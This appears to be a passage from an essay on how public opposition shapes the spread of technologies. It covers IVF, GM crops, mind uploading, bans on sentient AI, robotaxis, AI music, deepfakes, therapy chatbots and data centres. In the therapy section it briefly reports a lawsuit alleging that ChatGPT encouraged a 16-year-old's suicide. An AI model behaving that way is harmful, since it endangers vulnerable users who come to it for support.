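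Pollsters questioned Americans less than two weeks later, and an appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) gives the results. Gallup found that 60% favoured the procedure and 27% opposed it, and 53% said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child. In a Harris poll of women, 85% thought it should be available to married couples who needed it, but only 22% would offer it to single women who could not have children. And 63% wanted to prohibit it until further tests had shown whether it caused birth defects.

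Some commentators treat these polls as proof that people get used to whatever scientists invent. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* objects that the public approved of IVF from the start, so opinion didn't change much. The polls can't show who is right because they asked different questions. The 1969 question was about God's will, but in 1978 Gallup told respondents that IVF could give a husband and wife a child they could not otherwise have.

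Later polls show a clearer but smaller rise. In Australia, *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* found that support for IVF for infertile married couples grew from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. In a 2024 Gallup poll reported by Illinois Baptist, 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable, though Gallup found that only 49% said the same about destroying frozen embryos.

Healthy children probably did the most to reassure people about IVF. According to *A Baby Named Louise*, doctors carried out more than 60 tests on Louise Brown in her first days to convince sceptics that she was normal. In Distillations' *IVF* (2025), the writer Robin Marantz Henig recalls that people worried less as more healthy babies were born.

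Newspapers helped as well. Dow (2018) argues in *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’* that the British press made IVF seem normal by presenting the Browns as an ordinary, loving married couple. The *Daily Mail* had bought exclusive rights to their story, so it had a commercial reason to tell a happy one.

Clinics also made concessions. Henig describes how the first American clinic, in Virginia, promised to treat only married couples and to fertilise one egg at a time. It later dropped the one-egg rule without attracting much notice.

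American clinics now report more than 100,000 IVF births a year, according to the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026). ScienceAlert reports an estimate that IVF and related treatments had led to 10 to 13 million births worldwide by 2018. American opponents kept federal money out of the research, but this may have reduced their influence. Henig points out that a government can attach conditions to its research grants, whereas patients paid for IVF themselves, so clinics had little oversight.

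### Genetically modified crops

Opponents of genetically modified crops have been much more successful, at least in Europe. Most of these crops have added genes that let them survive weedkiller or kill insects. In 2001, when farmers were growing modified crops on about 50 million hectares, Brown and Duguid quoted a disappointed supporter who had pronounced food biotechnology "dead". Farmers now grow these crops on about 200 million hectares, roughly the area of Mexico.

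Genetically modified soya spread in Brazil even while it was illegal. A court blocked its sale in 1998, but farmers in the south smuggled in seed from Argentina, where it was legal, and could save part of each harvest to plant the next year. By 2003 they were growing so much that the government allowed them to sell the illegal crop, and a 2005 law made regular approval possible.

In the European Union, farmers grow only one genetically modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, on less than 0.1% of farmland, mostly in Spain. Farmers and seed companies stood to gain from modified crops, but shoppers saw little benefit to themselves. In a 2010 survey, 61% of Europeans opposed encouraging modified food and 23% supported it. Supermarkets removed modified food from their own-brand products, and since 2015 more than half of EU countries have banned the crops from all or part of their territory.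 But Europe also imports some 30 million tonnes of soya products a year, mostly from modified plants, to feed its animals, so the technology is still part of its food supply.

The EU is now relaxing its rules for gene editing, which can alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 its highest court put gene-edited plants under the strict rules for genetically modified crops, according to the IP Helpdesk's *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques* (2026). In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a regulation that divides gene-edited plants into two categories, on terms set out in its *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026).

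| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those with limited changes that ordinary breeding could have produced | Those with more extensive changes, or edited to tolerate weedkiller or make a known insecticide |
| Approval | Officials check that the plant qualifies | Full risk assessment and authorisation |
| Labels | On seed | Full labelling |
| National bans on growing | No | Yes |
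| Organic farming | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The EU's regulation on gene-edited crops took effect in July 2026, but it is expected to apply only from mid-2028, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *Gene edited crops get closer to market*. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reports that the new rules resemble those in the United States and Brazil, and that campaigners call them deregulation by the back door. The campaigners have lost ground, but they still influenced the rules, which require labels on seed, ban gene-edited plants from organic farming and treat weedkiller-tolerant plants strictly.

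### When opposition fails

Opposition has been least effective against technologies that people can easily copy. Suppose customs officers stop 90% of attempts to smuggle something abroad. A foreign mill that wants 100 machines will need about 1,000 attempts, so the ban works fairly well. But if 20 people each try to leave with the design, there is about an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, and foreign workshops can then build as many machines as they like. PGP consisted only of a design, so one copy abroad was enough for it to spread.

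A copied technology is most useful where a rival government allows it. Geneva's printers, Rhode Island's mills and Argentina's soya farmers were all outside the reach of the authorities who objected. American limits on IVF research did not apply in Britain.

Whether a technology spreads despite opposition also depends on who benefits. A childless couple could see what IVF offered them, and they didn't need their neighbours to use it too. Brazilian farmers had a similar reason to plant genetically modified crops illegally. European shoppers had no such reason to buy modified food, so companies found few allies among them.

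These cases should not discourage opponents too much. Anyone who looks for technologies that overcame opposition will find some, just as Maas found refusals by looking for them. The Luddites were also a minority in a country where few working men could vote, so their defeat is little evidence of what happens when most people object. Most Americans supported IVF as soon as it had produced a baby. The clearest case here of lasting opposition from a large majority is European resistance to genetically modified food, which has kept the crops out of most of Europe for a generation.

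### What people are afraid of losing

In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of technology policy at Harvard, studied 600 years of disputes over innovations, from coffee to genetically modified salmon. He argued that people usually resist an innovation because they expect to lose income, power, or a way of life that is part of who they are, and rarely just because it is new. Opposition is strongest when they think the benefits will go to a few people while the risks fall on many, or when they expect the losses soon and the benefits much later.

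Juma's theory explains why the Luddites could work with one machine and smash another. It also suggests that sharing the gains may do more to reduce opposition than explaining the science. Juma was a prominent supporter of genetically modified crops in Africa, and his theory can make opponents seem to be defending only their own interests, when sometimes they are also right about the danger, as the early critics of leaded petrol were.

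Margarine is one of Juma's best examples of opposition driven by self-interest. American dairy farmers presented it as a threat to health and honest trade, and in 1886 Congress taxed it. Several states banned yellow margarine, and a few required sellers to dye it pink. Wisconsin, a dairy state, banned the sale of yellow margarine until 1967. By then Americans were eating more margarine than butter, but for decades many families had had to buy it white and colour it at home.

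In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians barred its members from making records, because records and radio were replacing live bands. The strike lasted more than two years and did not stop recorded music from spreading, but the record companies agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a fund for out-of-work musicians. The fund's successor still pays musicians to give free concerts.

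## Public attitudes to mind uploading and conscious machines

Many people who object to mind uploading think it would kill them, so they may fear losing more than an income or a trade. Nobody can upload their mind yet, so the evidence about whether people would be willing to comes from surveys and from cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them.

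### What people tell pollsters

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes a supplement that asked 1,099 American adults whether they supported "humans using advanced technology in the future to upload their minds". According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 59% were opposed. The question is about what humans in general should do, so someone could oppose uploading as a policy and still accept it when dying, or support it without ever wanting it themselves.

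Residents of Dubai were more evenly divided. Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement*, asked 1,001 of them which uses of robot and digital avatars they would like to see in an ideal future Dubai. In the survey, 34.9% favoured moving one's consciousness into an avatar to become immortal, 35.2% opposed it and the rest were neutral. It was the least popular of 16 uses, far behind talking to people in other languages (77.5%). The sample was friendly to the technology (85% had a positive view of robots), so support across Dubai may be lower.

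Reactions also depend on the kind of immortality people imagine. *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality* (2025) reports that young Chinese people disliked the idea of physical immortality most, while their reactions to digital immortality were a mix of positive, negative and indifferent. Those who used many kinds of new media were the most receptive.

### The scientist who woke up in a computer

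The Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo has studied why some people condemn uploading. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), which he wrote with Drosinou and other colleagues, describes four studies with 952 participants. The participants read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines, which replace his neurons one at a time and copy each one to a computer. When the machines finish, his body falls limp and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal".

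| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 268 Americans, online | Nothing |
| Study 1 | 160 visitors to a Finnish library | Whether the mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain |
| Study 2 | 221 visitors to the same library | Whether the scientist's heart stopped, and whether the story described how he felt afterwards |
| Study 3 | 303 Finnish students, online | Nothing |

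None of the variations made a detectable difference. The researchers concluded that people object to the transfer itself, wherever the mind ends up. That conclusion may be too strong, because only about 40 people read each version in Study 1, and a sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect.

Participants' traits predicted their answers better. In all four studies, people who knew and liked science fiction approved more, and people who cared about moral purity approved less. Moral purity means the belief that some acts are wrong because they are degrading or unnatural, even if they hurt nobody. In Studies 2 and 3, people easily disgusted by sexual matters also approved less. Sensitivity to disease and dirt made no difference, so the objection doesn't seem to be a fear of contamination by the machines. Laakasuo later told PsyPost, in *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism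 predicts support for mind upload*, that the group had repeatedly found the link with sexual disgust but "cannot make heads or tails" of it.

These effects are real but modest. In Study 3, purity, sexual disgust and science fiction together explained about 9% of the differences between people. The average participant didn't find the story revolting, rating how disgusting or dirty the scientist's actions were at just under 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. The link with science fiction doesn't prove that reading it changes minds, because people who already like the idea of living in a computer may be more likely to read novels about it.

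In Study 2, people who feared death more approved of uploading slightly more, though the link faded once the researchers took disgust into account. Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemn suicide approved of uploading more. But they describe their suicide scale as running from condemnation to acceptance, in which case their figures would mean the opposite, so it is safer to ignore this result.

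After the researchers accounted for moral values, religion was linked to attitudes toward mind uploading among the Americans but not among the Finns. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a study of 1,007 people, found that approval of uploading was lowest among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their own lives mattered. They may have less to gain from uploading, since they already expect to survive death.

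In the story used in these experiments, the scientist wakes up after being uploaded, so participants know that uploading works, which a real volunteer would not know beforehand. Any remaining condemnation therefore mostly reflects dislike of the idea rather than doubt that it is possible.

### Whether the copy would be you

Someone who feels no disgust at uploading might still refuse it because they think the program would be a different person or would not be conscious. The philosopher Susan Schneider raises both objections in *Artificial You* (2019). Suppose a scanner leaves the brain unharmed. The person gets up afterwards, still ill and mortal, while a program elsewhere claims to be them. Schneider thinks the original clearly has not moved into the program. A scanner that destroys the brain produces exactly the same program, so it is hard to see why killing the original would mean that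 the person survives as the copy. She also thinks nobody yet knows whether computer chips can support consciousness. One test she proposes is to replace small parts of a living person's brain with chips and see whether any experience disappears.

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that even a modest doubt about whether an upload would be conscious should put people off uploading. He models the argument on Pascal's wager. A volunteer dies for nothing if the upload isn't conscious and gains something if it is, but by the time anyone can upload a brain, medicine will probably offer long and healthy lives to people who keep their bodies. As a made-up example, suppose uploading would add 1,000 years of life if it works and medicine would add 150 for certain. Someone who cares only about the expected number of years should then upload if the chance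 of surviving as a program is above 15%.

Agar's wager is a strong argument against uploading for a healthy person with good alternatives, but it does little to deter someone with a month to live. By the same expected-value reasoning, a 1% chance of another thousand years is worth ten years to that person.

Other philosophers think that preserving a person's psychology is enough. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the continuation of memories, intentions and character, whether or not the result is strictly the same person. On this view, the undamaged original in Schneider's scanner is no objection, because a person who branches into two has two successors, and each has what matters. Chalmers defends gradual uploading like the scientist's. If consciousness faded as chips replaced neurons, the person would at some stage sincerely report vivid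 experiences while feeling almost nothing, and he finds that hard to believe.

I see no sign that this dispute is close to being settled, and the experts are split.

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) cites a survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. About 40% said the traveller dies and 35% said the traveller survives. They were more pessimistic about replacing a brain with a digital emulation: about 54% said the person dies and 27% said the person survives. Even among people who have signed up for cryonics, only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

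The uploads would probably not share these doubts. Each would remember lying down in the scanner and waking up, and most would say that they had survived. Their saying so would not prove it, since a mere copy would say the same, but it might persuade relatives who were considering uploading.

### Sixty years of cryonics

Few people have signed up for cryonics, which offers a small chance of escaping death. The first patient, James Bedford, went into storage in California in January 1967. In the mid-2020s the Cryonics Institute in Michigan charged $28,000 to preserve a body, and Alcor in Arizona charged about $220,000, or $80,000 for the head alone. Many customers pay through life insurance. About 60 million people die every year, but in nearly sixty years cryonics organisations have preserved only around 600 people worldwide. Roughly 5,000 or 6,000 more have signed up.

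Doubt might be the main reason people decline cryonics. Price can't be, because millions of people could afford the cheaper service. US transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million, and by that standard $28,000 is a fair price for a 0.2% chance of another life. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for a 2025 paper, and the median respondent saw about a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain could in principle yield an emulation. But a customer also needs a good preservation, a company that lasts for a century or more, and somebody in the future who wants to revive them. If those chances were 20%, 10% and 30%, the overall chance, including the 40%, would be 0.24%. That is barely enough to justify the cheapest price, so a person could like the idea of cryonics and still sensibly decline it.

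Some people dislike mind uploading and cryonics however likely they are to work. Hanson has arranged to have his own brain frozen, and in 2010 the *New York Times Magazine* interviewed his wife, Peggy Jackson, a hospice social worker who objected to the plan. She asked what was so good about herself that she should live forever. Cryonics enthusiasts have complained about unwilling spouses for decades. A working technology would remove doubts about whether it can work, but objections like hers might remain.

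The American start-up Nectome has tested demand for uploading more directly. In 2018 it proposed to embalm the brains of terminally ill customers, while they were alive under anaesthetic, so that somebody could upload their minds later. The procedure would kill them, but 25 people, including Sam Altman, had paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to join the waiting list.

### How far brain emulation has come

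Doubt is certainly reasonable for now. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of only a few small animals' brains.

| Brain | Neurons | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete wiring map in 1986, but no simulation yet reproduces all the worm's behaviour |
| Adult fruit fly | 139,255 | Complete map in 2024, and a simulation driving a virtual body in 2026 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Map of a cubic millimetre, about 1/500 of the brain, in 2025 |
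| Human | About 86 billion | Map of a fragment about a millionth of the brain in 2024 |

The worm is the most discouraging case, because researchers have had a complete map of its nervous system for forty years and still cannot emulate it. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect one another or how the connections change with experience. Laakasuo and colleagues wrote in 2018 that researchers had put a copy of the worm's nervous system into a robot and that it worked like the original. This overstated the result, since the robot used the worm's wiring with drastically simplified neurons. The median neuroscientist in the 2025 survey expected the first human emulation around 2125.

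### Support for banning sentient AI

Machine minds built from scratch may arrive much sooner than uploads, and Americans seem ready to ban them. Since 2021 the AIMS survey has asked people whether they support "a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". It defines sentience as the capacity for good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering. The percentages exclude people with no opinion.

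| Survey | Support for a ban |
|---|---|
| AIMS 2021 | 58% |
| AIMS 2023 | 62% |
| AIMS 2023 supplement on safety | 70% |
| AIMS 2024 | 66% |

Before the 2021 results came out, users of the prediction site Metaculus had expected a much lower figure, with a median guess of about 24%, according to the Sentience Institute.

The figures depend on who answers and on what else the survey asks. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) put the 2024 questions to a second sample from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and only 57% backed a ban. These respondents were more liberal, better educated and more used to AI than the country as a whole. The 2023 supplement, which found the highest support, also asked people about human extinction and other dangers. Answers to statements that begin "I support" also need to be read with caution.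 In the same supplement, 71% agreed that they supported government regulation to slow AI down and 37% agreed that they opposed it, so some people probably agreed with both.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found much less public support for a ban. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers about AI with "subjective experience", meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view. Only 31% of the public agreed with a government ban, and 41% disagreed. Excluding those who neither agreed nor disagreed would raise support to 43%, still far below the AIMS figure. The AIMS definition mentions suffering, while "subjective experience" includes merely seeing or hearing, and people may be more willing to ban AI that can suffer than AI that can only see or hear.

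The same public was more willing to ask developers to hold back than to have governments ban the work. By 41% to 31%, people agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems. Some apparently think that building a conscious machine would be wrong but don't want the state to forbid it. Opposing a ban did not mean opposing all regulation, since about two-thirds of the public wanted regulation immediately. AI researchers were less inclined to restrict the work, with 66% against a government ban.

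The 2023 AIMS supplement defined "robots/AIs" for respondents as including virtual copies of human brains, so a ban using that definition would cover any upload that could feel. However, few people answering the AIMS question would have had uploads in mind.

### Laws against machine persons

Legislators have so far declared that machines are not persons, which is easier than banning conscious machines. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws were not only about AI. Utah's also covers lakes, plants and animals, and it followed proposals to give legal rights to the Great Salt Lake. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 was specifically about AI. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and stop them from marrying, owning property or running companies.

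Pope Leo XIV has also objected to giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, arguing that this could obscure human responsibility. His argument applies even if a machine can feel, because a company could blame a legal person that it had built and still controlled. The American public may see the problem somewhat differently. Most of the people Dreksler and colleagues surveyed wanted AI systems with subjective experience to be held accountable for their actions, although there was little support for giving them political rights.

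Attitudes like these could limit uploading by discouraging volunteers or by leading to laws against it. A shortage of volunteers would do little to stop it if uploads could find paid work and copy themselves. Even if only one American adult in 10,000 were willing, that would be more than 25,000 people, and Nectome found 25 people for a procedure that was certain to kill them and might achieve nothing.

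Law is therefore the likelier route, and majorities in some surveys say they would support it. But those opinions may change once the technology exists, and support for a ban on sentient AI has not yet led to one in the United States.

The personhood laws might not slow uploading. It isn't clear that they apply to uploads, since a court would have to decide whether an emulated human is an artificial intelligence or a human being. If they do apply, Hanson's lawyer could not sign a contract, keep her wages or borrow money to pay for a copy, and her heirs could inherit her house while she was running on somebody else's computer. That would discourage many volunteers, but the computer's owner would need only one volunteer. A law that only denies her personhood would not stop the owner from copying her.

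## Whether public reluctance changes which AI products spread

Unlike uploads, AI products are already on sale, so we can compare people's opinions of them with their behaviour and with what happened when somebody objected.

### Worried users

In a poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran the poll between 24 and 28 September 2026. "Too fast" was the answer of 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, according to Labow (2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), who gives the poll's margin of error as 2.9 percentage points.

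Other polls in 2026 produced similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey on 17–23 February in which 63% said "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. In a YouGov (2026) poll on 9–11 May, 71% said "too fast". A few weeks later, YouGov found that majorities in both parties and every age group said "too quickly".

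But people keep using AI more despite their concerns. Pew Research Center (2026) has regularly asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited or more concerned. In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 38% were more concerned than excited. That share rose to 52% by August 2023 and has hardly moved since; it was 52% again in June 2026. Use has grown throughout, and more than a billion people worldwide now use AI. Even among Americans aged 60 and over, the share using it in their personal lives rose from 36% to 50% between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

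These people may be consistent, just as a driver can support a lower speed limit and still keep up with traffic. Someone who gives up chatbots loses a convenience without slowing AI development. The polls were about the pace of the whole industry, so they are better evidence of how people might vote than of what they will buy.

Strong moral objections seem to make individuals use AI less. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes research by de Mello and colleagues, who measured how far people saw AI as a moral issue. A person one standard deviation higher on this scale used AI 42% less, even when it would have helped them personally. This is a correlation, and some other trait might explain both the moral views and the lower use. A company can also grow quickly while some customers use its product less, if it is gaining others.

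Votes might have more effect than boycotts, but worried voters have no obvious party to support. In the September poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39% said they trusted neither party to do a good job with it.

### Which jobs people would hand over

Public resistance to AI would be a weak barrier if it came only from doubts about how well AI works, because better AI would remove it. In 2025, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations to find out how much of the resistance comes from such doubts. Participants rated a sample of the occupations twice, first for AI as it was and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than a person and at lower cost.

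If someone stops objecting to an AI accountant once it outperforms human accountants, the objection was about performance, but an objection that persists is more likely to be one of principle. Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* and SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) report the results.

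| Public view of automating the occupation | Share of occupations |
|---|---|
| Support with AI as it was in 2025 | 30% |
| Support if AI were better and cheaper | 58% |
| No clear support even then | 42% |
| Strong moral repugnance | 12% |

The 12% includes clergy, childcare workers, funeral directors, athletes and artists. People would hand over some other jobs but stayed ambivalent about occupations such as baker, sports physician and nuclear reactor operator. Using AI to assist workers was far more popular, with about 94% in favour.

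Answers about the reactor operator may reflect doubt that a machine would be as good as the survey told people to imagine, rather than a moral objection, which is a limit of the method. Any one job's place on the list is also less reliable than the overall shares. Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports 23,570 ratings, or about 25 for each occupation, so if half the raters supported automating a job, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points.

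According to SUFE's article, survey participants were also never asked whether they were comfortable with AI taking over their own occupation, and Riley expects that they may be less relaxed once that starts happening. Cashiers may fight to keep their jobs, as the Luddites did, even if everyone else is willing to replace them.

The jump from 30% to 58% gives Barnett and colleagues some support, since it suggests that much of the public's resistance will fade as AI improves. But even if AI does every job better and more cheaply, Americans may still want people to do some of them. Whether they get their wish depends on who chooses between AI and a person. A funeral director's customers can go elsewhere if they dislike the use of AI, but a bank's customers may never learn that the bank used AI to reject their loan applications.

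### Driverless taxis

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week in American cities. In a 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, 61% of American drivers were afraid of riding in a self-driving vehicle and only 13% said they would trust one, but a taxi service can fill its cars from that 13%.

Waymo's safety record is good. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the MIT researcher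 Bryan Reimer points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its past record may not show how safe the current fleet is.

On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had driven into a construction closure near Burlingame six days earlier, and another had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. The state had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the regulator's complaint about "recurring incursions" despite the company's corrections. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continues to carry passengers on city streets.

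A regulator has more reason to stop a whole fleet after one car's mistake than to stop all human drivers after one person's. If one driver misunderstands a row of cones, the next probably won't, but Waymo's cars share software and may all make the same mistake.

California's objection is about performance, and Waymo can answer it by showing that its cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. New York's is harder to answer because safer cars won't satisfy drivers who fear for their jobs. Those drivers had campaigned against a plan to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City. Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew it in February, according to Bloomberg's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 drivers, celebrated the decision, according to Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi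 Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*. WGY's *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget* (2026) reports that one alliance now wants a law requiring a human driver in every vehicle. Zipper's *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (2026) reports that officials let a trial of eight Waymo cars in New York City expire on 31 March.

Where driverless taxis spread has therefore depended on the law, and wherever they were legal, enough people wanted to use them. The general public's fear mattered less than organised opposition from a much smaller group with a lot to lose.

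In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California accused Cruise of withholding part of the video of the accident and suspended its permits. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The accident and the cover-up ended Cruise's service, but Waymo kept expanding.

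### AI music

AI can produce songs far faster than people will listen to them. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer* that in July, fully AI-generated tracks made up more than half of daily uploads to the French streaming service Deezer for the first time. The service receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, but they account for only 1–3% of listening, according to 송 (2026) in *Deezer, 하루 9만 곡 밀려드는 AI 음악 검색서 지운다*.

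Even the 1–3% figure overstates how often people choose AI music. Deezer judged that in 2025 up to 85% of plays of these tracks were fraudulent, with bots playing songs to generate royalties. If AI music had 2% of all plays and 85% of those were fake, people playing AI music would account for 0.3% of all plays.

AI songs may get few plays for two reasons other than public taste. First, they compete with decades of older music, and most new songs by people get hardly any plays either. A fairer test would compare AI songs with human songs uploaded in the same month by equally unknown artists. Second, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer has so far kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations, which makes listeners less likely to come across them and develop a taste for them.

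In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, which Deezer commissioned from the pollster Ipsos, 80% wanted labels on AI music and 69% thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. Among streaming users, 74% thought they had no AI music in their playlists, but Deezer's own data show that 57% have some (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). If the two figures describe the same kind of user, at least 31% have AI music without knowing it. In an earlier Deezer survey, 97% of people couldn't tell AI songs from human ones.

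Listeners who dislike AI music can avoid it only if somebody labels it. By the end of 2026, Deezer plans to add a switch that removes AI music from search results. The company has a commercial interest in presenting itself as the service for human music, but the number of people who use the switch will be better evidence of public reluctance than a survey.

Copyright claims have changed how AI music services work more than how much AI music people make. Record companies sued the song generators Suno and Udio in 2024. When Udio settled with Universal Music in October 2025, it stopped letting users download their songs and agreed to build a licensed service that would keep songs on its platform. But people can still make AI songs with other tools. They upload so many because the songs cost little to make, though few people hear them because of weak demand and Deezer's decisions.

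### Sexual deepfakes

Refusing to buy an AI product doesn't protect people when others can use it on them. "Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, usually without the consent of the person pictured. In 2025 the publication Indicator found that 85 such websites together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. The women and girls in the photographs may object strongly, but their objections don't hurt the websites' business unless the law backs them.

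Around the start of 2026, users had Elon Musk's chatbot Grok undress people in photographs on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature after governments threatened or took action.

An EU ban on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). Law is the decisive influence here, since nudification apps already work and people are willing to buy them. It is too early to know how well people will obey the ban. A person with the right software can make such pictures at home, just as anyone with a copy of PGP could encrypt an email. But a website needs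 hosting, advertising and a way to take payments, and authorities can pressure the companies that provide them.

The same amendment to the EU's AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 or later, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). European legislators agreed quickly on a product that obviously harmed people and that nobody respectable defended, but they gave employers and software companies more time to comply with rules on products they wanted to use or sell.

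### Therapy from a chatbot

Friis and Riley found that therapists were among the workers whom people least wanted AI to replace. In August 2025, Illinois wrote that reluctance into law by banning anyone from providing therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work and, with the patient's consent, for tasks such as analysing recorded sessions, but they can't let AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to patients as a therapist.

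The law made at least one product, the mental health support app Ash, unavailable in Illinois. Its makers complained that the state had shut out a specialised app but left people free to confide in general chatbots, which don't advertise themselves as therapists.

They had a commercial reason to complain, but the gap they described was real. Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (2025). About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and more than nine in ten of those had found it helpful. The advice may not have been good, but young people were already using AI for something that adults tell pollsters is repugnant.

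A person may think that a suffering patient deserves a human being and still type their own worries into a chatbot late at night, when no therapist is available and nobody will find out. Friis and Riley asked people about replacing an occupation, whereas the young people in McBain's survey may not have thought they were replacing anyone.

Regulation also helped end Woebot, a therapy chatbot that about 1.5 million people had used. The company closed it in June 2025, and its founder mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. General chatbots did not need this approval because their makers did not sell them as treatment.

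Liability has since put some pressure on those chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. In this field, laws have determined which products may be called therapy, and lawsuits have influenced how general chatbots behave, but the use of AI for comfort has depended on demand and continued despite a ban on the job title.

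### Data centres

Protesters have had more effect on AI data centres than on most uses of AI. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, reported that local opposition helped block $18 billion of American data-centre projects and delay another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted $98 billion blocked or delayed in the next three months. The news site Heatmap found that developers cancelled at least 25 projects after local opposition in 2025, compared with six in 2024.

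Delayed projects in these totals may still open, and developers may have had other reasons to cancel projects. Dollar totals also depend on what companies said they would spend, which can be far more than they would have spent. Even so, the rise in cancellations is large enough that these problems probably don't account for all of it.

Most local campaigners object to data centres rather than to AI itself. They worry about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland, and might oppose an aluminium smelter for the same reasons. This makes the opposition unusually broad, because even people who use chatbots every day can join it. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres became a prominent issue in major races before the November 2026 elections.

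But blocking a building in one place doesn't prevent it in another. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre called Project Blue, partly because of the water it would use. The developer went ahead outside the city, but in response to residents' objections it switched to a cooling system that needed much less water. It also arranged to buy power from the local utility.

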